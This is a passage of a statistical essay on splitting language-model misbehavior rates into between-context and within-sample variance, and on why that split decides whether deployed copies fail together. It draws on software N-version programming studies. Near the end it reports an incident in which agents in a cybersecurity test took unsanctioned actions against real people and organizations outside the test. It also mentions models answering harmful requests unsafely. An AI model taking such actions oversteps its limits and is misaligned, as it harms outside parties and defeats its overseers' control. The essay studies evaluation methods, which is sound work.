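# How a Language Model's Misbehavior Rate Splits Between Contexts and Samples

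## What a single misbehavior rate leaves out

Developers and outside testers measure how often a language model misbehaves by putting it in many test situations. The misbehavior might be helping with a crime, lying to a user, or deleting files that nobody asked the model to touch. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another language model, labels each response as misbehavior or not. The misbehavior rate is the share of responses labeled as misbehavior, and it is usually the only figure the tester publishes.

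A rate of 10 percent sounds like a complete statement, but it fits very different models. Suppose a tester tries ten situations ten times each and gets ten failures in the hundred responses. The failures could fall like this, with ✗ for a failure:

| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | · | · | · | ✗ | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| B | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | ✗ | · |
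| C | ✗ | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| D | · | · | · | · | · | · | ✗ | · | · | · |
| E | · | · | ✗ | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| F | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | ✗ |
| G | · | · | · | · | · | ✗ | · | · | · | · |
| H | · | ✗ | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| I | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | ✗ | · | · |
| J | · | · | · | · | ✗ | · | · | · | · | · |

Or like this:

| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
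|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| B | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| C | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| D | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| E | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| F | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| G | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| H | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
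| I | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| J | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

The first model is slightly unreliable in every situation. The second behaves well in nine situations but fails every time in situation D, so a developer trying to fix it knows to investigate that one. This difference also determines whether several copies of a model fail separately or all at once when they face the same situation.

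(The first table is tidier than chance would make it. If every situation carries the same one-in-ten risk, a row of ten responses comes out clean about 35 percent of the time. A real table of this kind would have three or four clean rows and two or three rows with more than one failure.)

### Why one input gives many outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a single unlikely draw near the beginning can turn a refusal into compliance.

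The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's score for each token by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. If a token that opens a refusal has odds of 9 to 1 over a token that opens compliance at temperature 1, the odds are 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 3 to 1 at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

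Greedy decoding doesn't remove misbehavior. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the small model Gemma-3N-E4B-it still failed at a rate of about 5.5 percent at temperature zero. Greedy decoding also doesn't reliably give the same response twice. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran VibeThinker-3B twice on the same 200 harmful requests with greedy decoding. At most one response in 100 was identical in both runs. Responses that differed typically matched for the first 400 or 500 characters before diverging, as one would expect if tiny rounding differences occasionally change which token ranks highest.

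Latif and colleagues observed an actual rate of 10 percent in one of their two runs, where the judge, another language model, marked 20 of the 200 responses unsafe by a majority of five readings per response. In the other run, it marked 14 unsafe. When they took eight responses per request at temperature 0.6, the rate was 15.4 percent (247 of 1,600), though the change in temperature may explain some of the difference. The 20 unsafe responses could come from 20 requests that the model always answers unsafely, or from a much longer list of requests that it occasionally answers unsafely, 20 of which happened to get unsafe answers in that run.

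### The rate of one context and the average over many

A *context* is everything the model receives before it acts: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the user's message, any tools and documents, and the conversation history. A *sample* is one independent response to a given context. When the model acts as an agent over many steps, a sample is one full run. In the two tables, each row is a context and each cell is a sample.

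The *per-context rate*, p(x), is the probability that a fresh sample from context x shows the misbehavior. It depends on the model and its sampling settings, so changing the temperature can change it. We can only estimate p(x) from samples. One failure in ten samples suggests a rate around 0.1, but a rate of 0.03 or 0.3 could easily have produced the same result.

The *mean rate*, μ, is the average of p(x) over a stated population of contexts. A published misbehavior rate estimates μ. Its value depends on the population, so a model's μ over ordinary office requests is quite different from its μ over a collection of harmful ones. Latif and colleagues write their unsafe rate as such an average, over both requests and responses, and warn that it also depends on the judge and the decoding settings.

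Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, describe testing as a draw in two stages. First, a context is drawn from the population, with its own rate. Then the model produces k samples, each of which succeeds or fails independently at that rate. Their rate is the probability of answering a benchmark question correctly, but the algebra is the same for misbehavior. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, trace this setup to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s asked how ability varies across a large group of people when each has answered only a few test questions. Their paper models each person as a coin with its own unknown bias, tossed only a few times.

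### Splitting the variance

The outcome Y of one sample from a randomly chosen context is 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 otherwise. The variance of Y measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Any yes/no outcome with mean μ has variance μ(1−μ), so a 10 percent misbehavior rate gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

That unpredictability has two sources: which context comes up, and what the model does once the context is fixed. The law of total variance says that the two parts add up to the whole:

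μ(1−μ) = Var(p) + E[p(1−p)]

Here E is the average over contexts. Var(p) is the *between-context variance*, how much the per-context rate differs from one context to another. E[p(1−p)] is the *within-context variance*, the randomness that remains when the context stays the same. For yes/no outcomes, the two terms add up to μ(1−μ). The within-context term is E[p] − E[p²], and since E[p] = μ and E[p²] = μ² + Var(p), it equals μ − μ² − Var(p). Adding Var(p) gives μ − μ², which is μ(1−μ).

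The left-hand side depends only on μ. At a 10 percent rate, the total is 0.09 however the failures are spread over contexts, so an increase in one term means an equal decrease in the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Randomness within questions was the larger part of the variance at temperature 0.8, and differences between questions were the larger part at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

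A single number then describes the split. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the between-context share of the total:

ρ = Var(p) / [μ(1−μ)]

This ratio is 0 if every context has the same rate and 1 if each context either always or never fails. The name comes from studies of clustered data, such as patients within clinics or households within villages. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* defines ρ as the correlation between two observations from the same cluster, and shows that it equals the ratio above when observations are independent given the cluster. For a language model, each context is a cluster. Two samples from one context both fail with probability E[p²], so their covariance is E[p²] − μ², which is Var(p) again.

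Anyone who takes ρ from standard software should check how it is defined. Some packages fit a logistic model and report a correlation on an unobserved continuous scale behind the yes/no outcomes. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns that this figure is not interchangeable with the correlation between the outcomes themselves.

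### Three models with the same 10 percent

When ρ = 0, every context has p(x) = 0.1, so Var(p) is zero and all 0.09 of the variance lies within contexts. The first table shows this case. Knowing the context does not help predict a failure.

At ρ = 1, one context in ten has p(x) = 1 and the rest have p(x) = 0. The variance of p is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the variance within contexts is zero. The second table shows this case, in which the context determines whether the model misbehaves.

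Real models can fall anywhere between the two extremes, and a beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how their per-context rates vary. Beta distributions cover the interval from 0 to 1 and have two shape parameters, α and β. The mean μ is α/(α+β) and the variance is μ(1−μ)/(α+β+1), so ρ is 1/(α+β+1). For example, α = 0.15 and β = 1.35 give μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4, with a between-context variance of 0.036 and a within-context variance of 0.054.

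The 10 percent average is a poor description of nearly every context in this population, because failure rates are very unevenly distributed across contexts. A little over half of the contexts (53 percent) fail less than once in a hundred samples, and three quarters fail less often than the average. About 6 percent fail more than half the time, and these produce 44 percent of all the failures. Only about one context in 180 fails more than 90 percent of the time. If we drew ten samples from each of ten contexts, we would expect about seven contexts to show no failures, with the failures spread unevenly among the other three.

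The beta shape is an assumption that real models may not follow, but there is some reason to take the middle case seriously. Wang found that models' accuracy on individual questions fits a beta distribution whose two parameters add up to 1, which implies ρ = 0.5. Those data pool models of similar accuracy and measure only correctness, so they don't give ρ for any one model's misbehavior.

### Why one sample per context cannot show the split

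Most testing collects one response per context. Zhang and colleagues list well-known benchmarks and leaderboards that do this, some with greedy decoding and some with random sampling. This is a reasonable way to estimate μ, but it gives no information about ρ, however many contexts are tested.

Suppose a tester draws n contexts independently from the population and takes one sample from each. Before anyone knows which context has come up, the probability of a failure is the average of p(x) over every context that could have come up, and that average is μ. The same holds for each of the n draws, and the draws are independent. So the whole dataset behaves like n tosses of one coin with bias μ, and any particular sequence with s failures has probability

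μ^s × (1−μ)^(n−s)

This expression depends only on the mean of the per-context rates, so the three models above produce each possible dataset with the same probability. With 100 contexts, each model gives 10 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 3. No statistical method can tell the models apart from such data, even with a million contexts.

With one sample per context, the estimated rate's error bar doesn't show how much misbehavior varies between contexts either. Zhang and colleagues show that with n contexts and k samples from each, the estimated rate has variance [μ(1−μ) − Var(p)]/(nk) + Var(p)/n, where p is the probability of misbehavior in a given context and μ is the mean of p across contexts. When k = 1, the Var(p) terms cancel, leaving μ(1−μ)/n.

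Outside information about the contexts can partly resolve this ambiguity. Suppose half the contexts give the model access to tools, and the model misbehaves in 20 percent of samples from those contexts and never in the others. Taking one sample from each of enough contexts would reveal this difference, which accounts for a between-context variance of 0.01 and so puts ρ at 0.11 or more. ρ could be higher because the 20 percent rate within the group with tools is as ambiguous as the original 10 percent.

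A context that failed once may rarely fail when sampled again. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares the usual mistake, treating every failed context as a bad one, to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in experimental psychology, in which a researcher treats one random draw as a fixed property of the item tested. A context that passed once may also be unsafe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a test of 313 harmful queries on Llama-3.1-8B. With one response per query, 1.6 percent of the queries produced harmful output. With 10,000 responses per query, 74.0 percent produced it at least once.

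### What a second sample adds

Two samples per context are the minimum that can reveal the split, because two outcomes from the same context can agree or disagree. Both fail with probability μ² + Var(p), so the between-context variance now shows up in the counts. For the three models:

| ρ | One sample: fails | Two samples: neither fails | Two samples: exactly one fails | Two samples: both fail |
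|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 84.6% | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Tian, Kong and Valiant make the same argument with coins in *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017). If many coins are each tossed twice, and the four possible results (HH, HT, TH and TT) each turn up about a quarter of the time, then nearly every coin must be close to fair. If the biases varied much around one half, matching pairs would outnumber mixed ones.

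The second sample has to be a fresh one. If the software stores the first response and returns it again, every pair will match and ρ will appear to be 1 regardless of the model. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* checked for this before any analysis by confirming that each combination of model, prompt and temperature had 100 distinct samples.

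With enough contexts, two samples from each can identify ρ but not the full shape of the distribution. Tian and colleagues show that t samples per context carry information only about the averages of p, p² and so on up to the t-th power. For example, a population might have 78 percent of contexts that never fail and 22 percent that fail 46 percent of the time. Its mean rate is 0.1 and its ρ is 0.4, so it gives exactly the middle row of the table, even though the beta population has no contexts that never fail. A third sample begins to distinguish the two populations: all three samples fail in 2.8 percent of contexts under the beta distribution and in 2.1 percent under the other.

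## Why the split decides whether copies fail together

A company that deploys a language model usually runs many copies at once. A *copy* is one running instance of the model, and all copies have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behavior). Ten thousand customers may each use a separate copy, or one customer may use fifty copies on a single project. If the model misbehaves 10 percent of the time, the company should expect an average of 100 failures per 1,000 copies. That average could come from 100 failures every time, or from 1,000 failures one time in ten and none the rest of the time. Which of these happens depends on ρ and on how many copies share a context.

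### Two copies in one context

Suppose two copies receive the same context x, and the software draws each copy's tokens separately. Each copy fails with probability p(x). Given x, knowing whether one copy failed doesn't change the probability that the other did, which statisticians call *conditional independence*. This no longer holds if the copies can read each other's messages, or if the software reuses the same random numbers for both.

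Under conditional independence, both copies fail with probability p(x)². Averaging over contexts gives

E[p²] = μ² + Var(p) = μ² + ρμ(1−μ)

The first term, μ², is the product of the two failure rates. The second term is the extra risk from sharing a context, and it equals the covariance between the two outcomes. As with any two samples from one context, the correlation between the two copies' failures is ρ.

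Dividing the joint probability by μ gives the chance that the second copy fails given that the first has failed, which is μ + ρ(1−μ). With a 10 percent mean rate, this is 10 percent at ρ = 0, 46 percent at ρ = 0.4 and 100 percent at ρ = 1. When ρ is above 0, the first failure raises this chance because it is evidence that the context is one where failures are more likely, even though neither copy influences the other.

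### Copies with contexts of their own

If each copy of a model gets its own context, drawn independently from the population, a high ρ does not make the copies fail together. Whatever the value of ρ, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

Each copy fails with probability μ regardless of which contexts the other copies get, which is also why a tester who takes one sample per context can't measure ρ. With 1,000 copies and a 10 percent mean rate, the number of failures averages 100 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 9.5. This holds even for a model that always fails in one context out of ten, because about 100 of the copies will get a context in which the model fails.

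The split matters when several copies receive the same context, or when one copy receives it repeatedly. A customer-service model that gets an identical question 500 times a day is in the same position as 500 copies that each get the question once. If an office runs the same 1,000 tasks every morning, each with a different context, about 100 fail each morning at any ρ. At ρ = 1 the same tasks fail every time, while at ρ = 0 yesterday's failures don't help predict today's.

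### How much the number of failures varies

Suppose N copies work in groups of m. Each group shares one context, and the groups' contexts are independent of each other. The variance of the number of failures in one group has two parts. Each of the m copies contributes its own variance, μ(1−μ). Each copy also has a covariance of ρμ(1−μ) with each of the other m−1 copies, which adds m(m−1)ρμ(1−μ) for the group. Adding the two parts and multiplying by the N/m groups gives

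Variance of the number of failures = Nμ(1−μ)[1 + (m−1)ρ]

When m = 1, the bracket equals 1 and ρ drops out, which is the case of copies with their own contexts. For 1,000 copies with a 10 percent mean rate, the standard deviations are:

| Contexts | Copies per context | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.5 | 60 | 95 |
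| 1 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 190 | 300 |

The expected number of failures is 100 in every cell, but "100 plus or minus 190" describes the outcomes in the bottom row poorly. If the per-context rates follow the beta distribution with ρ = 0.4, then a little over half the time about ten or fewer copies fail, and about 6 percent of the time more than 500 do.

A small ρ can matter a lot when many copies share a context, because the formula multiplies ρ by m−1. At ρ = 0.01, two copies in one context both fail 1.09 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, a difference a tester would struggle to notice. With 1,000 copies in that context, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 31, more than three times its value at ρ = 0.

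### Harms that need one failure and harms that need many

Whether a high ρ is bad depends on the harm. A single failure can cause some harms, such as when one copy publishes a password or deletes the only version of a database. Other harms happen only when many copies fail at once. If ten copies each check a payment and any one can block it, a fraudulent payment goes through only if all ten miss it.

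For ten copies that share one context, with a 10 percent mean rate, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one copy fails | 65% | 31% | 10% |
| At least six copies fail | 0.015% | 5.9% | 10% |
| All ten copies fail | 1 in 10 billion | 0.6% | 10% |

Groups of ten average one failure in every column. At ρ = 0, most groups have at least one failure, usually only one or two. At ρ = 1, all ten copies fail together in one group out of ten, and the other nine have no failures.

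The same trade-off appears if we start with a rate of 0.1 in every context and change it to 0 in half the contexts and 0.2 in the other half. The chance that at least one of ten copies fails becomes 0 in the first half and 89 percent in the second, so the average falls from 65 percent to 45 percent. The chance that all ten fail is still tiny, but it is about 500 times what it was.

Adding copies makes the difference larger. With 1,000 copies in one context, at least one failure is practically certain at ρ = 0. The probability is about 65 percent at ρ = 0.4 under the beta distribution, and it remains 10 percent at ρ = 1.

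For groups of more than two copies, μ and ρ do not determine these probabilities, so the middle column depends on the beta assumption. In the other population with ρ = 0.4, copies fail 46 percent of the time in 22 percent of contexts and never fail in the rest. Ten copies then produce at least one failure in 22 percent of contexts, compared with 31 percent under the beta distribution. All ten fail in about one context in 11,000, compared with one in 164. Two populations can therefore have the same failure probabilities for pairs of copies, while the probability that all ten copies fail differs by a factor of more than 60.

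### Contexts that are similar but not identical

Copies in a real deployment often receive contexts that are close to each other without being the same. Suppose one copy gets context x and another gets x′, which differs in the user's name or in some of the documents. If the software samples the two responses separately, both copies fail with probability p(x)p(x′). Averaged over the pairs of contexts that the deployment produces, this is

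E[p(x)p(x′)] = μ² + Cov(p(x), p(x′))

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two rates tend to be high together. It is zero for independently drawn contexts and equals Var(p) for identical contexts. If the two rates have correlation r, the copies' failures have correlation r × ρ. For example, if r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, the failures have correlation 0.2.

How quickly r falls as contexts diverge depends on the cause of the failure. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews cases in which identical copies of ordinary programs received slightly different inputs. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of their software only loosely in step, and they survived 82 percent of software failures. Many of those failures happened only in a particular state of the machine, which the second copy didn't share. Ammann and Knight reran failed programs on slightly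 altered inputs, and the probability of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 percent, depending on the fault. So two contexts that look alike may not be a *shared context*, which has to match in every respect that affects the behavior.

A single event can also link contexts that look different. A software update might change the output of a tool that every copy uses. A news story might appear in every copy's search results, or a widely read document might turn up in thousands of unrelated tasks.

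Suppose a model misbehaves 4 percent of the time on ordinary days and 64 percent of the time on days with such an event, and one day in ten has one. The mean rate is 10 percent. For two copies working on the same day, the covariance of their rates is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6², or 0.0324. Dividing by 0.09 gives a correlation of 0.36 between their failures, even if no two copies ever receive the same context. With 1,000 copies, about 40 fail on an ordinary day and about 640 on a day with an event. A tester who collected contexts only on ordinary days would report a rate of 4 percent and miss the higher rate on days with an event.

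### The precedent from software reliability

Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system runs every program on each input and uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million. Engineers hoped that keeping the teams apart would make the failures independent.

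Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that using separate teams does not guarantee independent failures. They considered a large population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs fail on input x. If two programmers are picked at random and never communicate, their programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the programs fail together with probability E[θ²]. This is the formula for two copies in a shared context, with θ(x) in place of p(x) and a randomly chosen program in place of a fresh sample.

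Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for essentially every input. They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails 26 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they were independent, so ρ is 0.04.

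A correlation this small can undo most of the benefit of voting. Eckhardt and Lee invented a population of programmers in which about 99 percent of inputs cause no programmer to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only one in ten to fail. A single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and the figures imply a ρ of about 0.03. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but in this model it cuts the rate by only about two. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs takes seventeen versions in the model, compared with five under independence.

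Voting can make results worse on the hardest inputs. If 60 percent of programmers fail on some input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. The same is true of copies of a language model in contexts where p(x) is above one half, which make up about 6 percent of contexts in the beta example. In those contexts, a majority of a large group of copies will almost always fail.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ. The best-known experiment came soon after. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked students at two universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million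 random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. More than one overlooked a way in which three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. But a shared mistake didn't always produce shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer at limited precision. This mistake caused more than one program to fail on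 the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. They also suggested that testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones. They limited their conclusion to the one small program they had studied and didn't claim that voting is useless. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three versions of the program that voted were on average ten times as reliable as single versions.

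Variation in difficulty need not make versions fail together more often if the teams find different inputs difficult. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) modeled versions built with two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The extra term in the joint-failure formula then becomes the covariance between θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the versions fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one in another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

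### What changes when the copies share weights

The comparison with software works because in both cases an input arrives and then something random determines whether the system fails on it. For Eckhardt and Lee, the random part is which programmer wrote the program, while for copies of a language model it is only the sampling of tokens.

Copies of a language model can fall anywhere between copies of one ordinary program and programs by separate teams in how often they fail together. Copies of an ordinary program have the same faults, so an input that triggers one makes them all fail, as at ρ = 1. Two copies of a language model can respond differently to the same context. But a bad habit the model picked up in training is in the weights of every copy, whereas separate programmers have different training and habits. Copies in an identical context also can't benefit from the negative covariance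 that Littlewood and Miller described, because the covariance between copies is Var(p), which is never below zero.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) give some idea of how much shared weights add. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of students, and obtained 48 acceptable programs from various combinations of model, agent software and programming language. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs used the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. So different models can fail together too, though voting still helped. It reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

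Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared groups of programs from one model with groups from several. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. With majority voting, groups of five programs from the same model achieved 24 percent of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently, and groups that mixed models achieved 44 percent.

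These percentages describe how finished programs behave on many test inputs, so they are not estimates of ρ. They also do not show that mixed groups are always better. The five-program groups from a single model solved 94 percent of problems and the mixed groups solved 91 percent, perhaps because the stronger models supplied more of the single-model groups.

Shared weights also make the copies' failures dependent even when every copy has its own context. The binomial result assumes a known mean rate. Suppose a company releases a new model whose rate is equally likely to be 5 percent or 15 percent. All 1,000 copies share the true rate, so about 50 or about 150 of them fail, and from the company's point of view the standard deviation of the number of failures is 51 instead of 9.5. Littlewood and Miller noted a similar symmetry in the software model, where the choice of program and the choice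 of input play interchangeable roles. Testing more contexts can reduce the company's uncertainty by giving a better estimate of μ, but it can't reduce the correlation between copies that share a context.

Testers can estimate p(x) for a language model more easily than they could estimate θ(x) for the software of the 1980s. Littlewood and colleagues considered θ(x) practically impossible to estimate for any particular input, because it would take many independently written programs. To estimate p(x), a tester only has to run the model repeatedly on the same context.

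## Deciding what counts as one context and one sample

To run a model repeatedly on the same context, a tester first has to decide what counts as the same. Suppose a shop's support assistant gets the message "Please cancel my order". The tester could hold any of these fixed:

- the exact text, including the system prompt and every document
- the request, in any wording ("I've changed my mind, don't send it")
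- the scenario, while the customer's name, the product and the price change
- the system prompt, with whatever the shop's customers happen to write
- the task type, such as cancellations at any shop

Only the exact text is a context in the strict sense. The other choices group many exact texts together, and a group's failure rate is the average over its texts. A tester can calculate ρ at any of these levels, and its value for the same model can vary greatly between them.

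For example, suppose a model handles two types of task, with five requests of each type and two wordings of each request. That makes 20 texts, all equally common. The model always fails on two of them and never on the other 18. The two bad texts belong to different task types. The mean rate is 10 percent, and ρ depends on what the tester holds fixed:

| Held fixed | Failure rates | Var(p) | ρ | Standard deviation of failures among 100 copies |
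|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | 10% for both types | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Request | 50% for two requests, 0% for eight | 0.04 | 0.44 | 20 |
| Exact text | 100% for two texts, 0% for 18 | 0.09 | 1 | 30 |

The last column is for 100 copies that share whatever the first column names and get the rest at random.

ρ can only rise or stay the same as the definition gets finer. Let C be a coarse grouping and F a finer one, with every F group inside a single C group. Then p_C is the average of p_F within each C group, and the law of total variance gives

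Var(p_F) = Var(p_C) + E[Var(p_F | C)] ≥ Var(p_C)

The total stays at μ(1−μ), so the within-context variance falls by the same amount.

The proof applies only when one grouping is nested inside the other. System prompts and task types aren't nested, because one system prompt can cover many task types and one task type can appear under many system prompts. Either grouping could therefore have the higher ρ.

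### Choosing the level that copies share

A context can be defined too finely. If a tester also fixed the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens, ρ would be 1 for almost any model, apart from the small variation that remains even at temperature zero. That ρ would be useless for predicting how separately sampled copies behave.

A context should be defined by what the deployed copies share. If a company sends one prompt to ten copies and takes a majority vote, the copies share the exact text. If 200 employees ask their own questions about the same contract, the copies share a document. In the second case, ρ for exact texts would overstate how often the copies fail together, and ρ for task types could understate it.

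The formulas for copies that share a context also apply at a coarser level. If two copies share only the group C and draw everything else independently, they both fail with probability μ² + Var(p_C). In the example above, two copies that get the same request in independently chosen wordings both fail 5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for copies that get the same text.

A developer whose model runs under thousands of companies' system prompts needs ρ at the level of system prompts, because one bad prompt could affect all of a company's users. A company with a single system prompt can instead measure the failure rate under that prompt and use it as μ.

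### Separating scenario, wording and sampling

A *nested design* measures several levels at once. The tester chooses scenarios, writes several wordings of each scenario, and takes several samples from each wording. The total variance then has three parts:

μ(1−μ) = variance between scenarios + variance between wordings of a scenario + variance between samples of a wording

We can separate the parts by comparing pairs of samples. Two samples from the same text both fail with probability μ² plus the scenario and wording parts. If the samples come from two independently chosen wordings of one scenario, the probability is μ² plus the scenario part. If they come from two independently chosen scenarios, it is μ². If we treat the requests in the example as scenarios, these probabilities are 10, 5 and 1 percent. Subtracting each probability from the one before it gives 0.05 for wording and 0.04 for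 scenarios. These add up to the total variance of 0.09, so sampling contributes nothing.

The design needs more than one wording per scenario, because otherwise the effect of wording looks like a difference between scenarios. It also needs more than one sample per wording, so that the randomness of sampling isn't mistaken for an effect of wording.

This second problem limits what Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) could conclude in *Brittlebench*. They altered questions from standard benchmarks with typos, extra spaces, added phrases and paraphrases. In 99.8 percent of the cases they checked, the new version kept all the crucial information. They then split the variance in correctness into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for as much as half of a model's total variance.

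But Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. If a model answers every version of a question correctly half the time, wording has no effect on it, yet single runs will be right for some versions and wrong for others, and the method will count that difference as an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figure an upper bound on the effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* avoids the problem by sampling each model repeatedly on each prompt. In that study, randomness within a prompt made up between 10.56 and 33.70 percent of the total variance, which also includes differences between models.

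A tester whose design has more sources of variation can use *generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed for tests that depend on the choice of questions, examiners and occasions. Messing (2026) applies it to language models in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The tester first runs a small pilot study that combines test items with different wordings, temperatures and judges, and repeats each combination. The tester then fits a statistical model to estimate how much variance comes from each source, and uses the estimates to predict how precise a larger study would be. For instance, testing more items reduces the error from the choice of items but not the error from relying on a single judge.

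In Messing's analysis of 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the final average and repeated calls for less than 0.5 percent. Averaging cancels most of the noise in individual calls, which Messing notes is large for single items. The repeated calls also re-judged stored responses, so they don't measure how often the tested model would have responded differently. For both reasons, the low percentage for repeated calls doesn't show that ρ is close to 1.

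The same caution applies to Messing's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance of the average, and wording for less than 3 percent. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for a much larger share of the variance of single outcomes. The two results are compatible, partly because Messing's four wordings differed only mildly and changed accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

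### What one sample means for an agent

For an agent, one sample is a full run, including everything random that happens during it, such as the replies of another model that plays the user. A web page or database that every copy of the agent would see in the same form is part of their shared context. The software that runs the agent also belongs to the context because it sets the system prompt and the available tools, so Messing treats a change in this software as a change in the prompt.

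A single run can contain several misbehaviors, so counting actions and counting runs give different numbers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran into this in the summer of 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers gave seven models a difficult cybersecurity task over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations outside the test, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Its figures imply this breakdown:

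| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 0.16 actions per run, which is an average count, not the probability of misbehavior. Only 8 percent of runs had at least one action, and that figure combines 21 percent for Mythos 5, 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other models. AISI says the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Treating them as 19 independent failures would greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence.

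The 21 percent for Mythos 5 isn't a per-context rate either. The runs used two versions of the test environment, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Some agents also found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online. So the runs didn't all have the same context, and they weren't independent.

### Restarting from the beginning or from a midpoint

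An agent's early random choices become context for its later steps. If h is the history of a run up to some midpoint, then

p(x) = E[p(x, h)]

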